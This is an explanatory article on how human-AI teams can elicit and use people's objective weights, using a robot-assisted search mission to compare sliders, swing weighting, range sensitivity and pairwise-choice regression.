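# Eliciting human objective weights for human-AI teams

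## What is an objective weight, and why would an AI teammate need it?

An objective weight is a number that expresses how important one objective of a task is relative to the others. An objective is something the task should achieve, such as finishing quickly or avoiding injury. Weights matter when achieving more of one objective means achieving less of another, as is often the case when people share a task with an AI system. Two people can receive the same instructions and agree that speed and safety both matter, but still disagree about whether saving a minute is worth a given risk.

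An AI teammate needs an estimate of how much each person it advises values each objective. Without one, it has a poor basis for predicting when people will ignore its advice, and its designers cannot check whether the advice serves those people.

### A mission that sets health against time

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, built a video-game mission around one such conflict. The player is a soldier with 25 minutes to search 40 sites in a town, one after another. Some sites hold a threat. Before each search, a drone scans the site and reports how likely a threat is, and a recommender robot then advises the player whether to send in an armoured robot first. Deploying the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds and removes the danger. Going in without it is quicker, but the soldier loses 5 points of health if there is a threat.

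Of the 40 sites, 23 had a threat. Deploying at every site would take 10 of the 25 minutes, while never deploying would result in 115 points of damage. Most people will want something in between. Participants knew only that they should limit harm to the soldier and finish as fast as they could, so they had to choose the balance themselves. The recommender could not impose one, because the player made the final decision at every site.

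For the same mission, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) states that the person and the robot each have their own reward function, and that these may differ, so there is no single true one that the robot should discover.

### From a weight to a decision

A reward function is a formula that scores outcomes. In this mission it is a weighted sum of two losses:

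reward = −w × (health cost) − (1 − w) × (time cost)

The weight on health, w, is a number between 0 and 1, and the weight on time is 1 − w. In the simulation Bhat and colleagues ran before recruiting players, an injury has a health cost of 10, a deployment has a time cost of 10, and all other costs are 0.

That is enough to work out what a person with a given weight should do. Let p be the probability of a threat. Deploying costs 10 × (1 − w) for certain. Walking in unprotected costs 10 × w if a threat is there and nothing otherwise, which comes to 10 × w × p on average. Deploying is the better choice when the second figure exceeds the first, and the tens cancel:

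deploy when p > (1 − w)/w

With w = 0.9 the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so this person should deploy at any site where the threat probability is above 11%. With w = 0.8 it rises to 0.25. With w = 0.5 it reaches 1, so deploying is never the better choice, however dangerous the site looks. Bhat and colleagues likewise note that a robot with equal weights always does better in expectation by advising against deployment.

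The weight also affects behaviour very unevenly. Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the threshold by more than half, while moving from 0.1 to 0.5 changes nothing, because a person who follows the formula exactly will walk in unprotected at either weight. An error of 0.1 in estimating someone's weight could therefore matter a lot or not at all, depending on their true weight.

A weight can be easier to understand as an exchange rate, the number of units of one objective that a person gives up for one unit of another. Here the rate is w/(1 − w). At w = 0.9 it is 9, so the person accepts nine deployments to avoid one injury. If a deployment takes 15 seconds, the person accepts two and a quarter minutes per injury avoided. That time falls to one minute at w = 0.8 and 15 seconds at w = 0.5.

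Not everyone will accept the trade-offs that a weighted sum allows. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which advises British officials on choices with conflicting objectives, points out that methods of this type let good performance on one criterion make up for poor performance on another. In the mission, enough saved time can offset any number of injuries, and the fifteenth injury lowers the score by exactly as much as the first. A player with very little health left would probably disagree with that scoring. As a partial remedy, the guide suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and discarding any option that falls below it before the weighing starts, but the mission's reward function has no such minimums.

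### People who choose the better option most of the time

Nobody applies a threshold with perfect consistency. Players misjudge probabilities, get impatient, or press the wrong key. Models of human behaviour usually allow for this with a noisy-choice rule, which assumes that people choose better-scoring options more often, but not always. Other names for it are Boltzmann choice and logistic choice. For two options it reads:

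P(deploy) = 1/(1 + exp(−k × reward difference))

The reward difference is the expected reward of deploying minus the expected reward of walking in. The rationality coefficient k sets how strongly choices follow reward. At k = 0 the person picks at random, and as k grows the rule approaches the sharp threshold.

At a site with a threat probability of 0.3, a person with w = 0.9 gets a reward of −10 × 0.1 = −1 for deploying and an expected reward of −10 × 0.9 × 0.3 = −2.7 for walking in. The difference is 1.7, so with k = 1, the value Bhat and colleagues gave their simulated humans, the person deploys with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.7)), or about 0.85. At the same site, the probability is about 0.60 for a person with w = 0.8, because 0.3 is only just above that person's threshold, and about 0.03 for a person with w = 0.5.

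Bhat and colleagues apply the rule only to the choices a player makes after setting the robot's recommendation aside. In their model, trust determines how often that happens.

A published value of the coefficient k is also uninformative without the costs, because its effect depends on their scale. If an injury and a deployment each cost 1 instead of 10, the thresholds don't change, but the reward difference in the worked case shrinks to 0.17 and, with the same k, the predicted probability drops from 0.85 to 0.54.

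### Stated and revealed weights

There are two broad ways to find w. One is to ask the person, whose answer is called a stated weight. In the search mission that Bhat and colleagues ran with students at the University of Michigan, players set their stated weight before each mission by moving a marker along a line between saving health and saving time.

A revealed weight is one that an observer estimates from choices or actions. The simplest way to estimate it is to invert the threshold formula. A player who starts deploying once the threat probability passes p behaves as if w = 1/(1 + p), so someone who switches at 0.6 has a revealed weight of about 0.63. The Michigan robot estimated the weight more carefully, updating its estimate after every choice the player made. Such methods are called inverse reinforcement learning, which means estimating a reward function from observed behaviour. Weights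 can also be estimated from choices made outside the task. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) takes its weights from raters who looked at a reference layout and two attempts to reproduce it, then picked the closer attempt.

Any such measurement should be reliable and valid. A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. If a player sets the slider to 0.8 before one mission and 0.5 before the next without a change of mind, the answer is unreliable. A measure is valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture. If a player sets the slider to 0.8 every time but deploys only above a threat probability of 0.6, the answer is reliable but may be a poor guide to what the player will do.

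### Predicting, choosing a goal, keeping score

A team can use a person's objective weight in three ways, and people who argue about whether an AI should "have" human weights often fail to distinguish them.

One use is prediction. The AI puts the person's weight into the noisy-choice rule to forecast what the person will do. There is some direct evidence that teams do worse when the AI's model of its partner is wrong. Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang (in Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*) had 38 participants play a series of seven risky pursuit games with a robot partner. The robot modelled its partner either correctly or as having the opposite attitude to risk. With the wrong model, the team earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, and participants rated the robot as less trustworthy. The study is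 about attitudes to risk, which the researchers tried to induce by telling people how likely and how large the penalties were, so it applies to objective weights only by analogy. But the two are hard to separate in practice. A player who deploys at a 10% threat may care a great deal about health or may simply dislike gambling, and fitting a model with a single weight will give a high w in either case.

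An AI can also use a person's weight to set its own goal, so that it recommends whatever scores best under that weight. It can predict the person's behaviour without adopting their weight, and Bhat and Shi separated these two uses by comparing three robots. Their "non-learner" assumes that the person shares its own fixed weights. Their "non-adaptive learner" estimates the person's weights and uses them to forecast behaviour and to judge whether the person will afterwards consider a recommendation good, but it keeps pursuing its original goal. Their "adaptive learner" estimates the person's weights and adopts them as its own.

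Suppose the robot starts with equal weights, the player's weight is 0.9 and the threat probability is 0.3. Leaving trust aside, the non-learner ranks walking in above deploying and estimates a 3% chance that the player would independently choose to deploy. Once the non-adaptive learner has a good estimate of the player's weight, it puts that chance at 85% but still ranks walking in higher. The adaptive learner recommends deploying.

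Better prediction of a person's response can change a robot's advice even if the robot's goal stays fixed. The robot plans for the reward it expects after the person responds, so a recommendation the person is likely to reject has a lower expected reward than one the person will follow. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore expected the non-learner and the non-adaptive learner to give somewhat different recommendations, although both pursue the same objective.

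Whether an AI should go further and adopt the person's weights depends partly on the task. In a 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues doubt that a person's own values are always the best ones for the job at hand. That seems right. A robot can easily predict the choices of a player who will accept any injury to save a few seconds, but that doesn't mean it should help. Whether adopting the person's weights improves teamwork is a separate, empirical question, and the results of the Michigan experiments depended on what the robot assumed about people at the start.

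The remaining use is to score the team's result. After each mission the Michigan researchers computed

performance = w × (% of health left) + (1 − w) × (% of time left)

with w taken from the player's slider. A mission that ends with 60% of health and 20% of time left scores 56 for a player who set the slider to 0.9 and 28 for one who set it to 0.2, though the two played identically. The score also mixes the two kinds of weight. The adaptive robot pursues the weight it has inferred from the player's actions, while the score applies the weight that the player stated beforehand. If these differ, the robot could do exactly what it was built to do and lose points for it.

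### The same number in different units

A weight has no meaning without units. Weights of 0.8 for health and 0.2 for time cannot determine a decision until someone specifies how much health and how much time they refer to. The thresholds above hold for an injury cost of 10 and a deployment cost of 10, and would change with different costs.

In the team score, an injury takes 5 percentage points off the health term if health starts at 100 points, while a 15-second deployment uses 1% of a 25-minute mission. An injury is therefore five times as large as a deployment before any weight is applied, and the threshold becomes (1 − w)/(5w).

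Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a closely related mission in which the person can put on heavy protective gear. They set the weights to 1 for health and 0.2 for time. A person who meets a threat without gear loses 100 units of health and 50 of time. Searching a safe site takes 250 units of time with the gear and 30 without it. Rescaled to add up to 1, the health weight is 0.83. That weight would give a threshold of 0.2 in the first mission, but with this mission's losses of health and time, the gear is worth wearing only above a threat probability of about 0.47.

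The table gives the threat probability above which protection pays, for the same three weights under each set of costs.

| Weight on health | Costs of 10 and 10 | Percentage points of the team score | Protective-gear costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never pays | 0.20 | never pays |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

A player with a weight of 0.5 who wanted the best possible team score should deploy at every site with a threat probability above 20%. A robot with the same weight and the simulation's costs would advise against deploying at any of them. The two would disagree at most of the dangerous sites, even though their matching weights would make them appear to share the same values.

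Decision analysts deal with this by fixing the amounts before they ask for weights. The Government Analysis Function recommends setting a measurement scale and a range for each criterion, because people may otherwise interpret the criterion differently. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* advises that weights reflect the gap between the best and worst options as well as relative importance. People who rated importance directly failed to adjust for that gap in the experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Bhat and colleagues describe the Michigan slider as having saving health at one end and saving time at the other, and they mention no amount of either.

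## What does a single slider question ask people to report?

In the Michigan experiments, a player's stated weight came from where they placed one slider marker between saving health and saving time. Bhat and Shi asked for it before each of three missions, and Bhat and colleagues had used nearly the same slider in an earlier study with 12 engineering students. A single-item measure like this, which consists of one question, is quick to answer. That helps when players also rate their trust after each of 40 sites and fill in a questionnaire after every mission.

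The simplest way to turn the answer into a weight is to measure how far along the line the marker is. A marker four fifths of the way from time to health gives health a weight of 0.8. The weights must sum to one, so time has a weight of 0.2, and the player needs to report only one number.

As a result, a player cannot report that health and time both matter a great deal, or that neither does. Which option scores better depends only on the ratio of the weights, but predictions of the player's choices also depend on how large the weights are. In the noisy-choice rule, doubling both weights has the same effect as doubling the rationality coefficient k. Two players could therefore put the marker in the same place, even though the one who cares strongly about both objectives should choose more consistently than the one who cares little about either.

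Equal movements of the marker also represent very unequal changes in the exchange rate. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the number of deployments a player would accept per injury avoided from 1 to 1.5, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 4 to 9. If a preference slider moved in steps of 2 points out of 100, as the trust slider in the same experiments did, the single step from 96 to 98 would raise the exchange rate from 24 to 49. The typical weights that Bhat and Shi estimated from earlier players leaned towards health, so many people probably place their marker on the part of the line where small movements change the exchange rate most.

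### One player, several ways of asking

Suppose a player, Dana, would accept a delay of up to one minute to avoid one injury, and values every minute equally and every injury equally. If she thinks the slider compares one injury with one 15-second deployment, an injury is worth four deployments to her, so she sets the marker at 0.8.

If the researchers had Dana rate each objective separately from 0 to 10, she might give health a 9 and time a 6. Dividing each rating by the total gives health a weight of 0.6. This format lets her say that both objectives matter, but it doesn't make her consider giving up one for the other. She could also have given both a 9, for a weight of 0.5 each. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) used a stricter version, in which people rank the objectives, give the most important one 100 and score the rest relative to it.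 Dana would give time 25, which brings her weight on health back to 0.8.

Dividing 100 points between two objectives is equivalent to setting a slider, since giving 80 points to health leaves 20 for time. The formats differ only with three or more objectives, when a respondent can still divide 100 points but can no longer answer with one marker. Ratings and point division do behave differently in larger surveys. Chrzan and Golovashkina compared six ways of stating importance, including ratings and point division, in a customer satisfaction study with 1,284 respondents. They found that some methods clearly did better than others on speed, on how well the answers separated important attributes from unimportant ones, and on predictive validity.

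Ranking is the least informative format here. Dana puts health first, so her weight on health is above 0.5. At the simulation's costs, the weights between 0.5 and 1 cover every possible deployment threshold, so a robot's designers who had only her ranking would know almost nothing about what it should recommend. If they treated all those weights as equally likely, their best guess would be 0.75, which happens to be close to Dana's answer.

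Swing weighting takes more effort. Dana first imagines the worst mission, with the soldier's health at 0 and the armoured robot deployed at all 40 sites, which takes 10 minutes. This mission cannot happen, because deploying everywhere prevents every injury, but the method needs it as a starting point. Asked which objective she would move to its best level first, she picks health, so the swing in health gets 100. She then compares the swing in time with it. If full health is 100 points and each injury removes 5, the swing in health equals 20 injuries, which she values at 20 minutes. Saving 10 minutes is worth half as much, so the swing in time gets 50. Rescaled to sum to one, her weights are 0.67 for health and 0.33 for time.

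Dana's preferences are the same throughout, and 0.8 and 0.67 are both correct. The 0.8 compares one injury with one deployment, while the 0.67 compares all the health she could lose with all the time she could spend on deployments. The team score uses percentages of full health and of the whole 25-minute mission. Full health is worth 20 minutes to her, so the score would match her preferences only with a health weight of 20/(20 + 25), or 0.44. With 0.8 in the formula, one injury lowers the score as much as 20 deployments, or five minutes, although she would spend only one minute to avoid an injury. A careful and honest player could therefore put the marker in three different places, depending on which amounts she had in mind.

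### A slower robot and an unchanged mind

Now suppose that the armoured robot takes 60 seconds to deploy instead of 15. Dana still accepts one minute of delay per injury avoided, but a minute is now only long enough for one deployment. If her marker compares an injury with a deployment, she should move it from 0.8 to 0.5. The new setting correctly implies that she should never deploy the robot, because deploying it always adds a minute of delay, while walking in only risks an injury that she considers as bad as that delay.

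Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derived the general rule that if the range of outcomes on one objective grows fourfold, its weight relative to the others should grow fourfold too. For Dana, the ratio of the time weight to the health weight goes from 1/4 to 1.

This sounds wrong to many people, because Dana hasn't changed her mind about anything. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 psychology students, 20 of whom managed to follow the instructions, to weight six attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, then to do it again with a different range on one attribute. The students failed to adjust their weights properly, even though the instructions told them to take ranges into account. This was a hard test, because the changes were small. For example, the highest number of break-ins near an apartment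 was 20 a year in one version and 15 in the other. The result of a second experiment is harder to explain away, because the researchers doubled the range of one attribute in a simple choice between cars and asked directly whether the weights should change. Most participants said no. The researchers suspected that people already have plausible ranges in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to revise their weights for a particular set of options.

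Fifteen years later, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested a direct method, in which people state the ratios between weights, and a statistical regression procedure. Weights moved less than they should have with both, and the shortfall was larger for the direct method. The two researchers also devised an index of range sensitivity, which for Dana's weight on time is

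index = (new ratio − old ratio)/(correct ratio − old ratio)

where each ratio is the weight on time divided by the weight on health. An index of 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. In the search mission this ratio is also the deployment threshold, so the index shows how much of the way from 0.25 to 1 Dana's threshold has moved. In Monat's summary of the literature, the values from von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments run from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

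*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, by Fischer, added swing weighting and trade-off questions, which ask how much of one objective a person would give up for a stated amount of another. Both methods made people's weights respond to the range, though still less than they should. Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer argued that weights respond more to ranges the more a task makes people compare differences in value across objectives. The table shows where Dana would end up after the change to a 60-second deployment if she adjusted as much as Fischer's participants did. His experiments did not involve search missions, so the figures are only an illustration.

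| Method | Index | Weight on health after the change | Threat probability above which these weights favour deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Direct importance ratings | 0.12 | 0.75 | 34% |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.58 | 72% |
| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.54 | 72% to 84% |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.50 | never |

A robot that used the weights from Dana's direct ratings would advise her to deploy at any site with a threat probability above 34%, although by her own trade-off she should never deploy. If it used her weights from swing weighting, its advice would be wrong only at the most dangerous sites.

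Even that much adjustment can lead to the wrong decision. In one of Monat's worked examples, a buyer puts 70% of the weight on price when choosing between three cars whose prices differ by only $200. If the analyst stretches that $200 over the whole price scale and keeps the same weights, the cheapest car wins, despite being worst or joint worst on everything else. The correct weight on price would be about 18%. With an index of 0.62, the weight falls only to 51%, and the cheapest car still wins narrowly.

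The Michigan slider falls somewhere between these methods. It makes players weigh one objective against the other, which separate ratings do not, but it gives them no amounts to compare. If Fischer's explanation is right, answers should probably behave more like direct ratings than like swing weights.

Later experiments have mostly agreed with the early ones. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013) again found that direct ratios were less sensitive to range than swing and trade-off weights. It found the same for weights from the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare criteria two at a time. One exception may be relevant to a video game. Monat reports that Beattie and Baron found no range sensitivity in five of six experiments in 1991, but substantial sensitivity in the sixth, which used invented scales that participants could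 not relate to anything they knew. Players have no experience with armoured robots or five-point injuries, so they might rely on the amounts that the game shows them, although "health" and "time" are very familiar objectives.

### Changing the scale instead of the weights

Most decision analysts respond to range insensitivity by trying to get people to adjust their weights. Monat would keep the weights and instead set the scale by asking each person what levels of every objective they would consider excellent and terrible. On this view, people who call price twice as important as style already have such levels in mind, and their answer makes sense once the analyst knows those levels.

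Monat tested this with 42 students and staff choosing between three similarly priced cars. Almost everyone's weights put the same car first with either method. But for 14% of participants, swing weights ranked the car that Monat expected to come last above the expected runner-up. This never happened with importance weights on personal scales, and two thirds of participants preferred giving importance weights. These results are fairly weak evidence that personal scales are better in general. Monat deliberately chose cases in which swing weighting was likely to fail, and counted the expected order as correct. But the car expected to come last was $100 cheaper than the expected runner-up, and a buyer could sensibly prefer it. Von Nitzsch and Weber had also found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for stated ranges. Monat replies that they never asked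 people for their personal extremes.

The designers of the search mission could easily provide a fixed scale by labeling one end of the slider "all 100 points of health" and the other "all 25 minutes". Dana's correct answer would then be 0.44 whether a deployment took 15 seconds or 60, and it would suit the team score as well. But she might not put the marker there. Aubert, Lienert and von Helversen (2022) designed a game to make the ranges stand out and tested it with 174 participants (*Data for: Gamified environmental multi-criteria decision analysis*). Participants learned about the objectives both with and without the game, but they did not adjust their weights enough in either condition. The researchers call this range insensitivity an unresolved bias.

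### Answers that don't fit on the line

Fixed amounts would not help a player whose answer isn't a ratio. A marker at the midpoint might mean that she considers an injury and a deployment equally bad, that she has no idea, or, if the marker started there, that she didn't touch it. The formula assigns all three a weight of 0.5, which under the simulation's penalties amounts to a preference for never deploying. A robot that acted on that weight would send a player who was merely unsure into every building unprotected.

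The robot in the Michigan experiments represents uncertainty better because it keeps a distribution of possible weights, which starts wide and can narrow as the player makes choices. Its working estimate is the mean of that distribution, though, so a robot that starts with all weights equally likely also starts at 0.5. Players could similarly show their uncertainty with two markers, one for the lowest weight they consider reasonable and one for the highest.

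A hard limit is also difficult to report. Suppose Dana's rule is never to risk an injury. Her closest answer is the health end of the line, where her weight on health is 1 and her threshold is 0. She should then deploy wherever a threat is possible, as she wants. But she has also reported that time is worthless, so under the formula she has no reason to hurry at a site that is certainly empty. At 0.99, just short of the end, she should accept the risk at any site with a threat probability below about 1%.

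The noisy-choice rule makes the problem worse, because with k = 1 and a threat probability of 10%, a person with a weight of 1 on health still has a 27% chance of choosing to walk in unprotected. A player with a firm rule against this would presumably do it only by mistake. Dana also can't use the slider to set a minimum, such as keeping at least 50 points of health. Designers who want to respect such limits have to ask about them separately.

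A third objective causes a different problem, because it can make an accurate answer look wrong. Perhaps Dana also wants to spare the armoured robot because she expects to need it later. She might count a 15-second delay as 1 unit of harm, an injury as 4, and the wear on the robot from one deployment as 3. Her slider answer of 0.8 accurately reports how she weighs health against time. But the delay and wear from a deployment add up to 4 units, as much as an injury, so she has no reason to deploy unless a threat is certain. An observer who knew only about health and time would conclude that her true weight on health was 0.5 or lower and that she had misreported it.

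Bhat and Shi point out that their model can handle more than two objectives if the robot learns a distribution over each weight. A single slider would no longer be enough, since three objectives require two independent numbers. One option is to use a slider for each pair of objectives. This gives three answers when only two are needed, so the extra one can reveal contradictions.

### Practitioners who set the weights themselves

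Some people directly set the weights in an AI system's objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, practitioners usually adjust the reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates do this for Lunar Lander, a simulated task of landing a vehicle between two flags. The reward function is a weighted sum of eight features. Its default weights differ greatly in scale, so a practitioner can't just give every feature the same weight.

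The participants were working to someone else's preferences. One of the researchers acted as the expert, watched 148 pairs of landing attempts and picked the better attempt in each pair. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and tried to find weights that would reproduce the expert's choices. Everyone could check, pair by pair, whether the current weights gave more reward to the attempt that the expert preferred. Six of the 11 also saw a summary of the agreement, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. When there are no ties it is

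coefficient = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement)/(all pairs)

so weights that match the expert on 12 pairs out of 15 get a score of 0.6.

Muslimani and colleagues then trained landing systems on each participant's final weights. The systems landed on the pad in 63% of test runs for participants who had seen the score and in 20% for those who had not. The p-value of 0.042 came from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. The groups were also tiny. Among the five people who had not seen the score, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 are possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person's weights had worked, the difference would have been roughly halved. Participants who saw the score reported a workload about 30% lower, although they still adjusted the weights 44 times on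 average, compared with 50 for those who did not.

The failures in the group without the score may be more informative than the comparison. Four out of five trained practitioners ended up with weights that did not work, even though they knew what the expert wanted and could see the reward for every attempt and revise their weights as often as they liked. Finding eight weights is much harder than finding one, but a player in the search mission gets no feedback on the slider answer.

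As the player moves the marker, the screen could easily show the threat probability above which a robot with those weights would recommend deploying. Dana could then keep moving the marker until the advice looked right to her.

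## How are weights worked out from choices between two options?

Researchers can also estimate a person's weights by showing them two things at a time and asking which they prefer. This is usually called pairwise comparison, but the term covers two different tasks. In one, the person judges which of two objectives, such as health and time, matters more. In the other, the person chooses between two concrete outcomes, such as an 18-minute search mission with two injuries and a 20-minute mission with one. Only the second task specifies amounts, so the two tasks can give very different weights.

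### Comparing the objectives themselves

The best-known method for comparing objectives is the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. For each pair of objectives, a person says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). With only two objectives, this is equivalent to setting the weights with a slider, since an answer of 4 in favour of health gives health a weight of 0.8 and the other objective 0.2.

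With three or more objectives, some answers imply others, so an analyst can check them for consistency. Take the version of Dana who also wants to spare the armoured robot, and who counts a 15-second delay as 1 unit of harm, the wear from one deployment as 3 and an injury as 4. She calls health 4 times as important as time, and the robot 3 times as important as time. Health should then be 4/3 times as important as the robot, but she has to answer in whole numbers, so she says 1. Saaty's method arranges the answers and their reciprocals in a square table and takes the weights from its principal eigenvector, which is a compromise between the slightly inconsistent ratios. This gives Dana weights of 0.46 for health, 0.42 for the robot and 0.13 for time, compared with true values of 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125.

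The consistency check uses the table's largest eigenvalue. It equals the number of objectives, n, if all the ratios agree, and is larger if they don't:

consistency index = (largest eigenvalue − n)/(n − 1)

The analyst divides this index by the average index for randomly filled tables, which is about 0.58 for three objectives. If the ratio is above 0.1, Saaty's rule of thumb is to ask the person to reconsider. Dana's ratio is below 0.01. If she had called health 5 times as important as the robot, the ratio would have been 0.17.

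Passing the check only means that the answers agree with each other. They can still be insensitive to range, as Lin found. For example, Dana could give the same three ratios whether a deployment took 15 seconds or 60.

The NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt, uses a simpler version. It covers six sources of workload (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration), which make 15 pairs. Respondents pick the source in each pair that contributed more to their workload, and each source's weight is its number of picks divided by 15. They don't say how much more it contributed, so anyone who answers consistently gets weights of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15, 1/15 and 0, whether their top source was slightly or vastly more important than the next. That may be good enough for adjusting a workload score, but it would be useless in the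 search mission, where health and time make only one pair and Dana would have a weight of 1 on health and 0 on time.

### From choices to an exchange rate

When the options are outcomes, each choice puts a limit on the person's exchange rate between objectives, and the person doesn't have to decide what "important" means. If Dana accepts 30 extra seconds for one fewer injury, avoiding an injury is worth at least 30 seconds to her. If she then refuses two extra minutes for the same improvement, it is worth less than two minutes to her.

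Real choices are less tidy, so analysts fit a noisy-choice rule to them. For pairs, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If each option's score is a weighted sum of its outcomes, fitting the model is a logistic regression:

P(safer mission) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a × injuries avoided − b × extra minutes)))

Imagine that Dana faces both trade-offs many times. She picks the safer mission in 73% of cases when it takes 30 more seconds, and in 12% of cases when it takes two more minutes. The logarithms of the odds are about 1 and −2, which gives two equations:

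a − 0.5b = 1

a − 2b = −2

The solution is a = 2 and b = 2. Dividing a by b gives an exchange rate of one minute per injury. A 15-second deployment counts for 0.5, so her weight on health, for one injury against one deployment, is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. She would also have set the slider to 0.8 if she had been thinking of those amounts.

The person chooses between dozens of different pairs, most of which they see only once, and the regression finds the values of a and b that make those choices most probable. The practitioners in the Lunar Lander study did something similar by hand when they adjusted weights until the weights matched an expert's choices.

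The regression also recovers the overall size of the weights, which a slider can't record. If a and b were both 4, Dana's exchange rate would still be one minute per injury, but a robot could predict her choices with more confidence.

### Assigning work to a person or an AI

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) used this kind of regression to measure how much accuracy people would give up so that someone else could enjoy their work. Participants played a manager who assigns projects to either a human worker or an AI system. For each project, they saw the expected difference in accuracy, from 35 points in the AI's favour to 35 points in the human's. They also saw how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each of the 200 participants made decisions for 63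 of the 315 combinations.

The exchange rate was 3.46 enjoyment points per accuracy point, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.11 to 3.87. It took about 35 extra points of enjoyment to make up for the AI being 10 points less accurate.

The exchange rate depends on the scale used for each objective. If the enjoyment scale had run from −10 to 10, the same choices would have produced a rate of 0.346, so the rate doesn't show that accuracy mattered three and a half times as much as enjoyment. Comparing the full ranges that participants saw makes more sense. Accuracy varied by 70 points, which were worth 242 enjoyment points, and enjoyment varied by 200 points. The swing weight on accuracy would therefore be 0.55, which means the two objectives had nearly equal influence over these projects.

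Participants also cared more about sparing a worker an unpleasant project than about giving them a pleasant one. Collins and colleagues fitted the two halves of the enjoyment scale separately and found a rate of 3.01 for projects the worker would like less than their usual task and 4.05 for projects they would like more. Participants would therefore give up about 33 points of accuracy to avoid 100 points of dislike, but only about 25 to gain 100 points of enjoyment. A model with a single weight on enjoyment averages over this difference.

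Another 600 participants saw the same projects with a label describing the stakes as low, medium or high. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, which gives the approximate coefficient on accuracy.

| Stakes | Enjoyment points per accuracy point | Coefficient on enjoyment | Coefficient on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 0.026 | 0.10 |
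| High | 6.11 | 0.018 | 0.11 |

The exchange rate doubles from low to high stakes. It rises between low and medium stakes because accuracy counts for more, and between medium and high mostly because enjoyment counts for less. The extra weight on dislike was clear at medium and high stakes, but at low stakes it was too small to distinguish from chance. An AI that learned a manager's weights from routine projects would therefore probably misjudge what the same manager wants for a critical one.

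The regression pooled everyone's choices, so 3.46 describes the group and may not describe any single participant. If half the participants cared only about accuracy and the rest cared a lot about enjoyment, the pooled model would treat much of their disagreement as noise. The participants were also online workers imagining they were managers, and no real employee had to do the projects they assigned.

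The method can also fail to produce an exchange rate. Collins and colleagues gave the same projects to 21 language models, five of which always chose the more accurate worker at high stakes when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. The regression had no finite solution for three of these five, because their answers almost never varied. A player who refuses to risk an injury, whatever they are offered in return, would cause the same problem. Researchers would learn only that the player's exchange rate is higher than any they had offered.

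### Choosing which pairs to show

For many pairs, the person's choice is easy to predict. Dana will almost certainly refuse to spend four extra minutes to avoid one injury, so a robot learns very little by asking her about it. Researchers therefore often have an algorithm choose each new pair based on the answers so far.

In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues worked out weights from people's choices between pairs of simulated driving manoeuvres. Their algorithm kept a probability distribution over possible sets of weights and looked for the pair whose answer would rule out as much of that distribution as possible, whichever option the person chose. A flaw in this method is that two identical clips get the highest possible score. Every set of weights predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so the calculation halves the probability of each set and counts this as ruling out half the distribution,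 even though the answer would reveal nothing about the person's weights.

Most current methods use information gain instead, which is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known. The best questions are therefore ones where different weights predict different answers and the person can answer without much noise. The table gives an example in which a robot considers only two possibilities, that an injury is worth 30 seconds to the player or 90. The robot assigns them equal probability and sets b to 4 per minute.

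| Choice | Chance of the safer mission if an injury is worth 30 seconds | If it is worth 90 seconds | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical missions | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| One injury fewer for 10 more seconds | 79% | over 99% | 0.10 bits |
| One injury fewer for 60 more seconds | 12% | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| One injury fewer for 4 more minutes | near 0% | near 0% | near 0 bits |

With several objectives and a continuous range of weights, finding the exact best question takes too much computation. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, use a common shortcut in which the algorithm draws 50 candidate pairs at random before each question, scores them against 50 plausible sets of weights, and asks about the pair with the highest score.

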